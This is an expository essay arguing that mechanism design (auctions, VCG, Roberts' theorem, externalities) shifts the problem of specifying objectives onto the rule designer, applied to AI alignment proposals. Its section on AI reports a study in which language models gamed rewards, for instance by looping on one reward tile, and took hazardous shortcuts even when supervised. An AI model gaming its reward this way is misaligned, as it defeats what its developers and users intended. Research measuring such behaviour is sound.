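# Why mechanism design relocates the objective-specification problem to the mechanism designer

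## The claim and the ideas it depends on

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules under which self-interested people, each knowing things the others do not, produce an outcome that somebody wants. It covers auctions, voting systems, school assignment procedures and tax schedules. Leonid Hurwicz laid its foundations in the 1960s and early 1970s, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for this work. Researchers now apply the theory to AI systems too, hoping that good rules can make AI agents behave well whatever their own goals are. One objection is that such rules steer agents only towards a goal that somebody has already written down, so the difficulty of saying what people want would pass to whoever writes the rules.

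### Three bids for one item

Suppose a seller offers one item to three bidders, who submit sealed bids of 90, 60 and 30. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the item and pays the second-highest bid, so the first bidder wins and pays 60. If the item is worth 90 to her, she gains 30.

She could not have done better with another bid. She would still have paid 60 if she had bid 70 or 500, because her bid determines only whether she wins. Bidding less than 60 would have lost her the item and the gain of 30. The second bidder, who values the item at 60, could have won only by bidding above 90, and he would then have paid 90.

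The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let $v$ be what the item is worth to a bidder and $b$ the highest bid among the others, so that winning brings a gain of $v - b$. A bidder who bids truthfully wins and makes this gain when $v$ is larger than $b$, and loses the auction and avoids a loss when $v$ is smaller. No other bid does better, whatever the rivals do, so bidders don't have to guess each other's plans.

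The seller thus finds the person who values the item most without knowing in advance who that is. None of the bidders decided that this person should have it, since each simply wanted the item. The seller might have preferred the bidder with the least money or the one who had waited longest, and many sellers mainly want revenue. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, gives two usual standards for judging an auction: whether the assets reach the bidders who value them most, and whether the seller raises as much as possible. The two can conflict, because a seller who wants revenue will often set a minimum price and accept that the item sometimes stays unsold, even though a bidder values it more than the seller does.

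That choice also affects what the designer can achieve. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (2026) establishes a robust mechanism for a designer who wants the good to go to the agent with the highest valuation. If the designer instead wants to maximize total welfare, no such mechanism exists when even one agent lacks a link to everyone else in the network.

### The terms

A participant's *type* is what she privately knows, above all how much each outcome is worth to her. In the auction, the types are the values 90, 60 and 30. An *outcome* is what happens in the end, which in the auction means who gets the item and who pays what. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into an outcome, which often includes *payments*. Payments often keep people honest by making exaggeration expensive.

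The *designer* is whoever sets the rules and the goal they serve. Maskin's examples are a government that provides public goods, a seller who chooses the auction format, and the framers of a constitution who set the rules for elections. When a home buyer and a builder negotiate a contract, they are the designers.

The designer's goal can be stated as a social choice function or as an objective. A *social choice function* specifies which outcome should follow from each possible combination of types, such as giving the item to whoever values it most. An *objective* is the quantity the designer ranks outcomes by, such as total reported value, revenue or equality. Given an objective, the designer can build a social choice function by picking the best-scoring outcome for every combination of types.

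A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each participant does best by reporting truthfully. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes the strong form of the condition, for a mechanism that simply asks people for their types and applies the social choice function $f$, as

$$u_i(f(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_i) \;\geq\; u_i(f(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}), \theta_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the payoff of participant $i$, $\theta_i$ is her true type, $\theta_i'$ is any false report and $\theta_{-i}$ is the reports of everyone else. Each participant's payoff from reporting truthfully must be at least as high as from any lie, whatever the others report. A weaker form requires this only on average, given what the participant believes about the others. In both forms, $f$ appears on both sides of the inequality. The condition tests whether people would be honest under $f$ and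 has no term for whether $f$ is desirable.

Many sensible-looking rules fail the test. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) considers an object that is worth either 0 or 80 to its seller and either 100 or 20 to a buyer, with all values equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever trade would benefit them, sets the price halfway between. A seller whose true value is 0 expects a profit of 30 if he admits it. He therefore lies and says 80, which means he trades only half the time but at a price of 90, for an expected profit of 45.

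### The revelation principle

Designers could in principle invent any number of institutions, with several rounds of bidding, secret messages or penalties. They don't have to search through them all because of the revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the 1970s. By this principle, a designer can reproduce the equilibrium outcomes of any institution, even one in which people lie, with an incentive-compatible mechanism in which people report their types.

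In Myerson's version of the proof, a trusted mediator misreports on everyone's behalf. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction where the winner pays her own bid, bidders bid less than their true values. If there are three bidders, with values spread evenly and independently from zero up to some maximum, each does best to bid two thirds of her value, provided the others do the same. Suppose a mediator instead collects the true values, multiplies each by two thirds and enters the results as bids. A bidder with a value of 90 gets a bid of 60, which is what she would have chosen herself. She has no reason to mislead the mediator, because that would only change her bid to one that serves her less well.

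This makes it possible to prove that a social choice function is unachievable, because if no truthful mechanism delivers it, no institution of any kind will. In Myerson's trading example, a mediator needs a plan that buyer and seller will join voluntarily and answer honestly. Among plans that treat the two alike, the chance of trade is at most five sixths when exactly one of them is eager, so some trades that would benefit both must fail.

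The principle starts from the social choice function. Its statement opens with "If some mechanism implements this function" and doesn't specify where the function came from. Novikov describes the whole field as starting from the goal. In *From Goals to Means*, Hurwicz and Reiter (2010) describe a goal function as representing the outcomes "deemed desirable" in each possible environment, which doesn't specify who judges them desirable.

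An example of Maskin's shows how easily the choice of goal can go unnoticed. An energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob, whose rankings depend on how much they care about the future. Alice and Bob know which of two states holds, but the authority does not. It wants both to be "reasonably happy", which it takes to mean that each gets a first or second choice. By that standard, oil is right in one state and gas in the other. If the authority just asks for the state, Alice always names the one that favours gas and Bob the one that favours oil, and a coin toss decides. Maskin then builds a small game, with two moves for each player, in which self-interest leads Alice and Bob to the right fuel in both states. The game completely solves the authority's information problem, but the authority had already decided what "reasonably happy" meant before the game was built.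 An authority worried about carbon emissions might have wanted nuclear power in both states, and the analysis would have started from that goal instead.

### The objective-specification problem in AI

Developers of AI systems face a similar difficulty. They train a system on a reward they can measure, and the system gets better at earning it, whether or not the reward matches what anyone wanted. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should first make sure its goal is the one they want. A *misspecification* is a difference between the written objective and what the people concerned want. The objective-specification problem is the problem of avoiding such differences, or finding them before they do harm.

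Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured the gap by scoring language models twice in small grid worlds, once on the reward the model could observe and once on a hidden measure of how well it achieved the task's purpose. In one of these worlds, Boat Race, the intended task is to complete laps of a circuit, and arrow tiles on the circuit give a reward. In one run GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, ended up repeatedly stepping on and off one arrow tile without completing a lap. In another world, a shortcut crosses a hazardous area. All four models tested took it whether or not a supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the observed reward and 13 on the hidden measure.

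The researchers had deliberately not told the models what the tasks were for, so ambiguity could explain some of the gap. To check this, they instructed one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, where roughly 45 is attainable. A related model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, reached 48 without this instruction. Stating the goal therefore helped a good deal but did not determine how well a model would achieve it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) defines specification gaming as meeting the letter of an objective while missing its intent, and reports large differences between frontier models in how often they exploit weaknesses in how a task is scored.

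### Why markets look like a way round

If it is hard to instill the right goal in an agent, an appealing alternative is to rely on rules that do not require any participant to hold the common goal. In a second-price auction, for example, the item goes to the bidder who values it most, even though the bidders do not care about efficiency.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) propose this approach for AI in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* and illustrate it with a cake. Two AI agents each want as much cake as possible, while the human wants them to get equal shares. The human has one agent cut the cake and the other choose the first piece. The cutter still wants as much cake as possible, but it cuts evenly because it expects to be left with the smaller piece.

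*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea with sanctions, subtracting a penalty from an agent's payoff whenever the agent departs from prescribed behaviour. If the penalty is larger than the most any agent could gain by departing, and monitors catch every departure, then compliance is each agent's best response "regardless of internal preferences". That would be valuable because nobody can yet read an AI system's preferences reliably.

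Competition may help align AI models' behaviour with a user's aims without any penalties. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults several medical AI models, each biased towards its own company's drugs. No single model shares her aims, but the biases cancel out, so the average of the models' aims equals hers. They prove that when a user's utility is close to a weighted mix of the models' utilities, competition among the models can serve the user about as well as one perfectly aligned model would.

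Each of these schemes depends on a goal that exists before the agents arrive. The human wanted equal shares of cake, and somebody prescribed the behaviour that the sanctions protect. The doctor never has to write her goal down, because she acts on it in the market herself and it is already part of her own payoff. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) assume much less about the agents in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, leaving open what an AI agent wants, what it can do and what it knows, but they still take the human's payoff as a given function.

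Some proponents of the institutional approach accept that it relocates the specification problem. Pierucci and colleagues observe that a designer of sanctions faces a huge number of possible arrangements, and that this "transfers the alignment problem from agent design to institutional design". They think the exchange is worthwhile because checking a hundred agents for bad interactions means examining 4,950 pairs, whereas a designer checks a set of rules once and then only has to monitor each agent. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) warns that incentives in a market may go wrong because of the rules as well as the agents' goals.

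### The claim in four premises

The claim is that mechanism design moves the objective-specification problem to the designer and does not solve it. It rests on four premises.

1. Incentive compatibility does not select an objective. Truthful rules exist for more than one goal, so knowing that a rule is truthful does not tell anyone which goal to pursue. The best-known general rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, extends the second-price auction to other collective decisions, but it too comes with an objective, total reported value.

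2. Participants' self-interest does not restore what the objective omits. An *omission* is a misspecification in which something that matters is missing from the objective and the constraints altogether. Often the missing thing is an *externality*, an effect of the outcome on someone whose reports the mechanism does not collect. Economists know a similar gap from incomplete contracts, which are silent on some of what may happen. The premise would fail if participants pursuing their own payoffs reliably put the missing thing back.

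3. Somebody must therefore choose, often through decisions that look technical. Suppose one plan gives three people benefits of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each of them 6. A designer who adds up benefits prefers the first plan, by 21 to 18. One who looks at the worst-off person prefers the second, by 6 to 1. In code the difference is a single word, "sum" or "min", yet as *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes, settling on any particular formula of this kind takes a value judgment.

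4. Handing that choice to voters or to an AI system moves it again without removing it. Before a vote somebody has to decide who may take part, what the options are and how to count. An AI system that designs market rules needs a target to design towards, and somebody sets that target or sets up the training that produces it.

The first two premises concern what incentives can and cannot do, and theorems bear on them directly. The third is partly about how institutions work in practice, so it needs evidence from real cases. The fourth is the most ambitious, because it has to hold for every body or system that might take over the designer's choice.

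Even if all four hold, moving the problem may still be worth doing, depending on two further questions. The first is how a designer's omission spreads. Everyone who plays under a rule responds to the same payoffs, so competition might push them all to neglect whatever the rule leaves out, including participants who would otherwise have taken care of it. The second is whether errors concentrated in one objective are safer than errors scattered across many agents. Critics can read a single written objective, dispute it and have it corrected, but until they do, its faults affect everyone at once. Scattered errors may partly cancel, as the drug companies' tilts do in the doctor's case, but they will not if developers have all trained their agents on the same mistaken target.

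## What truthful reporting supplies and what it leaves to the designer

The VCG mechanism is a natural test of the premise that incentive compatibility does not select an objective. It works for almost any collective decision in which people can pay money, and it seems at first to need no goal from the designer because it adds up what the participants report.

### The VCG mechanism

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the mechanism in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. Each participant reports what every possible outcome is worth to them in money. The mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total and charges each participant the loss they cause the others. If $v_j(a)$ is the value that participant $j$ reports for outcome $a$, and $a^*$ is the winning outcome, participant $i$ pays

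$$p_i \;=\; \max_a \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*).$$

Participant $i$ pays the highest total value the others could have had if $i$ had stayed away, minus the total value they actually get. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid and everyone else pays nothing.

Now suppose three participants must choose between building plant A, building plant B and building neither. They value the outcomes as follows.

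| | Plant A | Plant B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Participant 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Participant 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 0 |

Plant A wins by 15 to 14. Without participant 1, plant B would have won, and it is worth 10 in total to the other two. They get only 5 from plant A, so participant 1 pays the difference, which is also 5. Plant A would have won without participant 2 (by 12 to 7) and without participant 3 (by 13 to 11), so those two pay nothing.

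The proof that honesty is best takes a few lines. Assume that a participant's payoff is the value of the outcome minus the payment, which economists call quasi-linear utility. If $v_i$ now stands for participant $i$'s true values, her payoff is

$$v_i(a^*) - p_i \;=\; \Big[\, v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*) \Big] \;-\; \max_a \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a).$$

Her report does not enter the last term, so she cannot affect it. The bracket is the sum of her true values and the others' reported values. When she reports truthfully, the mechanism picks the outcome that maximizes this sum, so no lie can give her a higher payoff, whatever the others report.

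Participant 2, for example, would prefer plant B. To get it, he would have to claim that B is worth more than 8 to him. He would then pay 5, because the others lose 5 when B replaces A, leaving him with 7 − 5 = 2. If he tells the truth, he gets plant A, which is worth 3 to him, and pays nothing.

The proof considers only one participant lying at a time, and VCG does not prevent participants from gaining by lying together. If participants 2 and 3 both claimed that B was worth 20 to them, B would win, and neither would pay anything because B would still have won if either one had been absent.

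The objective enters when the mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total value. Holmstrom (1979) states that the aim is an efficient public decision, defined as one that maximises the sum of the participants' values, before turning to what people will report. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considers the head of a conglomerate who wants the managers of its semi-autonomous units to report accurately and make the best decisions. The head takes the team's objective as given and looks for pay rules that lead the managers to behave as if they were a team.

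### Changing the objective without losing honesty

Nothing in the proof requires the designer to count everyone equally. Suppose the designer gives each participant $i$ a weight $w_i$ and each outcome $a$ a fixed bonus or penalty $c_a$, and selects the outcome with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i\, v_i(a) + c_a.$$

Economists call such a rule an *affine maximiser*. VCG is the special case with equal weights and no bonuses. To keep participants honest, the designer charges each of them the loss they cause to the rest of this score, divided by their own weight:

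$$p_i \;=\; \frac{1}{w_i}\left\{ \max_a \Big[ \sum_{j \neq i} w_j v_j(a) + c_a \Big] - \Big[ \sum_{j \neq i} w_j v_j(a^*) + c_{a^*} \Big] \right\}.$$

Participant $i$'s payoff multiplied by $w_i$ equals the designer's whole score minus a term that $i$ cannot affect, so the earlier argument still holds for any participant with a positive weight.

If the designer raises participant 2's weight to 1.5, plant A scores 10 + 4.5 + 2 = 16.5 and plant B scores 4 + 10.5 + 3 = 17.5, so B wins. Everyone still does best by telling the truth. Participant 2 pays 5 divided by 1.5, or about 3.33, and keeps about 3.67, more than the 3 he would have had if he had let A win. Participant 1 could force A through by exaggerating, but she would pay 7 for an outcome worth only 6 more to her than B.

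Bonuses can change the winner too.

| Designer's setting | Plant A | Plant B | Neither | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no bonuses | 15 | 14 | 0 | Plant A |
| Weight of 1.5 for participant 2 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 0 | Plant B |
| Bonus of 2 for plant B | 15 | 16 | 0 | Plant B |
| Bonus of 16 for building neither | 15 | 14 | 16 | Neither |

The participants report the same nine numbers honestly in every row, yet each of the three possible outcomes wins under some setting. Checking that the reports are honest therefore doesn't help the designer decide which row to use.

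These settings need not be arbitrary. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012) suggest in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* that the added term can be read as a statement of "societal values", such as the welfare of future generations, which individual preferences do not capture. A designer might have good reasons for a bonus of 16 for building neither plant, but those reasons would have to come from somewhere other than the reports.

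### Roberts' theorem

So far this suggests that a designer can attach honest reporting to any goal at all. That is false, and the best-known result about the limits is a theorem that the economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, give an exact statement. Suppose that

- there are at least three possible outcomes, and finitely many;
- participants may attach any value whatever to any outcome, and their payoffs are quasi-linear;
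- every outcome wins for at least some combination of reports.

Then a social choice function must be an affine maximiser if payments can make truthful reporting each participant's best choice whatever the others report. The weights cannot be negative, and at least one must be positive.

Without payments, the designer has far fewer truthful rules to choose from. If at least three outcomes are attainable and people may rank them in any way, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that the only truthful rules are dictatorships. A dictatorship is the affine maximiser that gives one participant all the weight. Payments therefore let the designer weigh several people's interests against each other, but only by adding them up, with weights.

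Carbajal and colleagues point out that the converse of the theorem needs an extra condition, because an affine maximiser can fail to be truthful if someone has a weight of zero. For example, a rule might always select participant 1's favourite outcome and, when she has several favourites, select the one that participant 2 likes least. Participant 2 has no weight, but he can still influence how the rule breaks ties, so he has a reason to misstate his tastes. The extra condition is that the tie-breaking rule must also be truthful.

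The theorem excludes some goals that many people find attractive. One of them is to select the outcome that is best for whoever values it least, the "min" rule from the earlier comparison of two plans. The two-plant example shows why it fails. Keep participants 1 and 2 as they are, and suppose participant 3 might be either of two types:

- If she values A at 10 and B at 4, the lowest value anyone attaches to A is 3 (participant 2's) and the lowest for B is 4. The rule selects B.
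- If she values A at 2 and B at 1, the lowest value for A is 2 and the lowest for B is 1. The rule selects A.

Participant 3's payment can depend on the outcome and on the others' reports, but not otherwise on her own report, because she would then choose whichever report secured the same outcome for a lower payment. So she effectively faces one price for A and one for B. If she values A at 10 and B at 4, she will accept B only if A costs at least 6 more. If she values A at 2 and B at 1, she will accept A only if it costs at most 1 more than B. No pair of prices meets both conditions, so no payment scheme makes the rule truthful.

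The first premise therefore needs a qualification. Requiring truthfulness rules out some objectives but leaves the designer to choose among the rest. Where Roberts' conditions hold, it rules out every objective that is not a weighted sum with fixed bonuses. A designer who cares most about the worst-off then has to relax a condition, for instance by accepting a weaker form of truthfulness or assuming that some valuations cannot occur. Weighted sums remain because payments can enforce them. That does not show that anybody wants them, and a designer who starts from what can be made truthful may end up treating a technical convenience as a goal.

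### What changes on narrower domains

Roberts' conditions are demanding because they require every valuation to be possible, and in most real decisions some are not. A rule that is truthful when every valuation is possible remains truthful when some are ruled out, because there are then fewer possible lies. Narrowing the domain can therefore add truthful rules but never remove any, so the designer has more rules to choose from where the theorem's conclusion fails.

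With only two outcomes, many truthful rules are not affine maximisers, as Marchant and Mishra note in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives*. Suppose the three participants vote between A and B. Participants 2 and 3 prefer B, so B wins, and nobody can gain by voting against their own preference. Majority voting is therefore truthful without payments, but it is not an affine maximiser, because it ignores how much participant 1 stands to lose. Carbajal and colleagues describe a large family of rules for two outcomes. The designer combines the participants' preferences for A over B in any score that rises whenever one of them rises, and builds A if the score is positive. For example, the score could be the sum of the square roots of the preferences for A minus the same sum for B, so that strong preferences count for less than they do under VCG. Participant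 1 prefers A by 6, while the others prefer B by 4 and by 1, so B would win by 3 to about 2.45.

The theorem can also fail when values have upper and lower limits. Mishra and Sen give an example with two participants, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1. Their rule mostly maximises total value, with a penalty of 1.5 on outcome $a$. But it always selects $c$ if participant 1 prefers $c$ to $b$ by at least half a unit and participant 2 prefers $b$ to $c$ by at least half a unit, even when participant 2's preference is much stronger. Suitable payments make this rule truthful, but no set of weights and bonuses reproduces it.

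Decisions with several separate parts give the designer another kind of freedom. Mishra, Nath and Roy (2017) study cases in which a participant's total value is the sum of her values for each part. They show that truthful rules that respect unanimous wishes can use different weights for each part. For example, a city could give one district extra weight when it chooses a power plant but not when it chooses a park.

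A single-item auction is narrower still, because each bidder cares only about whether she wins and what she pays. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) shows that when bidders' values are independent, a designer can find payments that make honest bidding an equilibrium for any rule under which a bidder's chance of winning never falls as her value rises. The designer still has to choose entire functions, and no fixed list of weights and bonuses could describe all of them.

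The theorem still holds on some narrower domains. Carbajal and colleagues extend it to continuous choices, such as the size of a public project, and to the assignment of trading routes among competing firms, where each firm privately knows which assignments would be worthless to it. Whether the theorem holds therefore depends on the domain, but the designer has the least freedom under the conditions that look most abstract, where nothing limits what people might value.

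### Revenue as the objective

Myerson's paper gives a second proof that honesty is compatible with very different goals, because his seller cares only about money. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In an ordinary second-price auction, the winner's value averages 2/3, and the price, which equals the lower bid, averages 1/3.

Suppose the seller adds a reserve price $R$, below which she will not sell. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Optimal Auctions*, calculate the revenue case by case:

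- With probability $R^2$ both bidders fall short, and the seller earns nothing.
- With probability $2R(1-R)$ only one bidder exceeds the reserve, and the price is $R$.
- With probability $(1-R)^2$ both exceed it, and the price averages $(1+2R)/3$.

Multiplying each price by its probability and adding up gives an expected revenue of

$$\frac{1 + 3R^2 - 4R^3}{3},$$

which is highest at $R = 1/2$, where it equals 5/12.

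The seller thus gains 1/12 on average, but the item now stays unsold a quarter of the time. The expected surplus, the total value the auction creates for the seller and bidders, falls from 2/3 to 7/12, and the part that goes to the bidders halves from 1/3 to 1/6.

Bidders still have no reason to lie, because the reserve price works like an extra bid from the seller. The reserve price is also equivalent to an outcome bonus, since running VCG with a bonus of 1/2 for the outcome "nobody gets the item" produces the same auction.

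In Myerson's revenue-maximising auction, the highest bidder sometimes loses. Suppose the first bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the second's anything from 0 to 60. The seller scores each bid by doubling it and subtracting the top of that bidder's range, and the highest score wins. A bid of 70 from the first bidder scores 40 and a bid of 55 from the second scores 50, so the second bidder wins and pays 50. This handicap stops the first bidder from getting the item at a low price when her value is high. Both bidders still do best by bidding their true values.

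Bidders can remain truthful even when the designer is mistaken. If the seller in the earlier example wrongly believes that values run up to 2, she will set a reserve price of 1 and never sell anything. The bidders will still have no reason to lie, so the fact that they bid truthfully gives no sign that something is wrong. Myerson notes that bidders remain honest when the seller has the probabilities wrong, but not necessarily when she misjudges how they would revise their own values after learning each other's. He says the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning applies to the whole method.

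The goals of maximizing revenue and maximizing total value sometimes conflict only slightly. *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Roughgarden, 2016) explains a theorem of Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer that if bidders' values come independently from the same sufficiently regular distribution, attracting one extra bidder earns the seller at least as much as setting the best possible reserve price. In this example, expected revenue is 1/2 with three bidders and no reserve, compared with 5/12 with two bidders and the best reserve. With ten bidders, a reserve of 1/2 would leave the item unsold only once in 1,024 auctions. A seller who picks the wrong one of these two goals therefore loses little in a crowded auction. Inviting more bidders does not help in this way with other goals, such as giving the item to the bidder with the least money.

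### How much of the problem the participants solve

A defender of mechanism design could accept all this and still object that "relocates" understates what the mechanism does. The designer starts out not knowing what anyone wants and ends up with a great deal of truthful information from people who would otherwise have had good reason to distort it.

Comparing how many numbers the participants and the designer supply shows how strong this reply is. With $n$ participants and $m$ outcomes, the participants supply $nm$ values. Under Roberts' theorem, the designer supplies $n$ weights and $m$ bonuses. Multiplying all of these by the same positive number changes nothing, so the designer can make the weights add up to one, which leaves $n-1$ weights to choose. Adding the same amount to every bonus also changes nothing, which leaves $m-1$ bonuses to choose, for a total of $n+m-2$ numbers. For 100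 participants and 10 outcomes, the participants supply 1,000 values and the designer 108. Only the differences between a participant's values affect the result, so 900 is a fairer count for the participants, but that is still far more than 108. A designer who had to discover those values by investigation would face a much larger task, and would be questioning people who gain by misleading the designer.

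The count does leave out some of the designer's choices, including how much participants pay. Novikov gives the general form of the VCG payments, in which the designer may add to each participant's bill any amount that depends only on what the others report. This addition never affects the incentive to report truthfully or the winning outcome, but it can change what people pay by large sums.

An example from Myerson shows that payments can shift all the gains to the seller without changing who wins. Two bidders each value an item at either 10 or 100, and each thinks the other's value is twice as likely to match their own as to differ. An ordinary second-price auction yields on average 40 for the seller and 30 for the bidders. Myerson's auction also always gives the item to a bidder who values it most, but anyone who reports 10 must accept a side bet that pays them 15 if the other bidder reports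 10 and costs them 30 if the other reports 100. A bidder whose value really is 10 breaks even on the bet on average. A bidder whose value is 100 is more likely to face another at 100, so by reporting 10 they would lose 15 on average, which cancels the gain from pretending. The seller can then charge a winner who reports 100 the full 100, and so takes all 70 on average, leaving the bidders nothing. Honesty is best in Myerson's auction only if the other bidder is honest too, but on that condition both auctions are truthful and efficient.

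The designer also chooses the $n$ participants and the $m$ outcomes before anyone reports a value. The definition of an affine maximiser in *Mechanisms with Payments* includes a restriction to some subset of the outcomes, so the designer can remove options without weakening anyone's incentive to report truthfully. If a cheaper plant C is never listed, the mechanism cannot select it, whatever the participants report.

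### Whether the remaining numbers are easy to set

The best argument that the weights and bonuses are easy to choose is that two simple principles determine them all. Treating every outcome alike removes the bonuses, and treating every participant alike makes the weights equal, which leaves VCG. Mishra and Sen defend the first principle, which they call neutrality, with the example of a city planner who can build an opera house, a school or a park. They argue that residents may differ about these projects, but that it is "perfectly reasonable" to assume the planner has no preference. That seems right for many decisions, and the designer can then fill in 108 numbers without any research.

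The claim that a rule is neutral is much less convincing when the outcome matters to someone who isn't reporting. Carbajal and colleagues observe that a rule stops being neutral once the social objective includes values of its own. Setting the bonus to zero is as much a judgment as setting it to 16, because it assumes that the reports contain everything that matters.

Equal weights raise a different difficulty because the mechanism measures value in money. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts' theorem to a class of participants whose payoffs need not be linear in money, provided that nobody loses by taking part and the mechanism never pays anyone. The truthful rules are again affine maximisers, and they add up willingness to pay. Suppose participant 2 needs plant B as badly as participant 1 needs plant A, but has less money and so offers 7 where she offers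 10. Equal weights treat his need as the smaller one. Some designers would correct for this and others would not. In the two-plant example, B wins once his weight passes 1.25. The designer cannot set that weight by asking him how poor he is, because he would gain by exaggerating if poorer participants got higher weights.

A case from online advertising suggests that even a single number can go wrong for years when the goal is clear. Advertisers bid for places beside Yahoo's search results, and in 2008 Yahoo used a reserve price of 10 cents for every search term, up from 1 cent originally. Roughgarden describes an experiment in which Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz used past bids to estimate what advertisers would pay for each of about half a million terms. For many of these terms, the theory recommended a reserve of 30 or 40 cents. Yahoo cautiously moved halfway from the old prices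 to the recommended ones, and its auction revenue rose by several per cent. (Yahoo's auction was not a truthful one, so the researchers had to infer advertisers' values from their bids.)

Yahoo knew that it wanted revenue, had records from which to estimate the right number, and could check afterwards whether revenue had gone up. That makes setting the number a statistical problem, which a designer can hand to software, as researchers do when they train neural networks to design auctions. A designer choosing the weights and bonuses for a public decision has none of these advantages. Records of past reports don't show how much a participant ought to count, or how large the penalty on plant A should be for harm to people nobody asked, and after the plant is built, no figure in the accounts shows whether the penalty was right.

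## Values that no participant's payoff carries

Suppose plant A also harms people who live downwind, and the harm comes to 4 units on the participants' scale. Nobody collects reports from them, so the VCG mechanism still selects plant A by 15 to 14, although the totals for everyone affected are 11 for A and 14 for B.

The payments do not correct this. Participant 1's payment of 5 covers only the loss to participants 2 and 3. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) describes such a payment as covering the exact harm an agent causes other agents, which is true of harm to agents who have submitted valuations. The residents have submitted none, so no participant's payment includes their 4 units. Participant 1 keeps 10 − 5 = 5 if A wins and would get 4 from B, so she has no selfish reason to raise the matter.

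A designer who knows about the harm can subtract a penalty from A's score, as an affine maximiser allows. With a penalty of 4, B wins by 14 to 11. The figure need not be exact, since a penalty of 2 or 10 would also make B win. But a penalty below 1 changes nothing, because A leads by 1. A designer who estimates the harm at 0.9 therefore gets the same plant as one who does not know about it. The accuracy she needs depends on how close the scores are, which she does not know in advance. She cannot wait to set the penalty until she has seen the reports, because participants who knew that their reports would affect it might have a reason to lie.

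People are not always selfish. If each of the three participants gave the harm a tenth of its full weight, each would value A at 0.4 less, A's total would fall to 13.8, and B would win without any penalty. If all three gave it full weight, the harm would be counted three times and A would score only 3. Sympathy can therefore correct for an omitted harm, but the size of the correction depends on how many sympathetic people happen to be bidding.

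### Inviting the missing parties

One remedy is to let the residents bid. If they join as a fourth participant who values A at −4 and the other outcomes at 0, B wins by 14 to 11 and the designer needs no penalty. But the residents then have to pay 1 to avoid being harmed, because their report changes the winner from A to B and the other three lose 1 in total. The designer cannot tell from the reports whether the residents have a right to clean air. A designer who thinks they do can refund the payment without weakening anyone's incentive to be honest, provided the refund depends only on what the others report.

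Getting people to turn up can also be difficult. Suppose the 4 units of loss are spread over a hundred households, at 0.04 each, and 26 of them must turn up to reverse the result. A household that expects all the others to stay away, or all of them to come, won't change the result by coming. If taking part takes even an hour's attention, the sensible choice in both cases is to stay at home.

People who are not yet born cannot bid. The designer could appoint a trustee to bid for them, but she would have to decide how much the trustee may offer, which is much the same decision as setting the penalty.

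Including everyone affected in the mechanism does not help much when one participant's values dwarf everyone else's. Ng and colleagues discuss the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system that makes paperclips until it has used up everything people need. They argue that a VCG-style mechanism would restrain such a system if it had to share the world with other capable agents. As production began to threaten those agents, the combined value they placed on stopping it would exceed the value the system placed on continuing, and the mechanism would select the outcome in which production stops. Ng and colleagues say that this works only on a "more-or-less level playing field". If one agent's welfare outweighs the sum of all the others', the mechanism selects the outcome in which that agent continues, because it has the highest total value. They also see no way to enforce the mechanism on powerful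 agents outside platforms built for the purpose.

### Need and ability to pay

Even when everyone is invited to take part, bids in money understate the needs of poorer people. Suppose an observer could compare people's welfare on a common scale, where one person values a good at 10 and a dollar at 1, while another values the good at 40 and a dollar at 4. Both will bid up to $10, although the second person would benefit four times as much from the good.

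In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) study a market of buyers and sellers who differ in this way. In a supplement to the paper, they prove that an incentive-compatible mechanism can reveal only the ratio between what the good and money are worth to each participant, apart from negligible exceptions. A better-designed auction would therefore not distinguish the two people. At best, the designer can estimate how much money is worth, on average, to people who would accept a given price, and use that average as the weight on their welfare.

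The weight can change which rule is best. In an example from a 2018 version of the paper, there are as many buyers as sellers, and each seller owns one item. The values people place on an item are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A unit of money is worth 1 to every buyer and $m$ to every seller, where a higher $m$ means poorer sellers. At a price of $p$, a share $1-p$ of the buyers want to buy and a share $mp$ of the sellers want to sell, so supply equals demand at a price of $1/(1+m)$.

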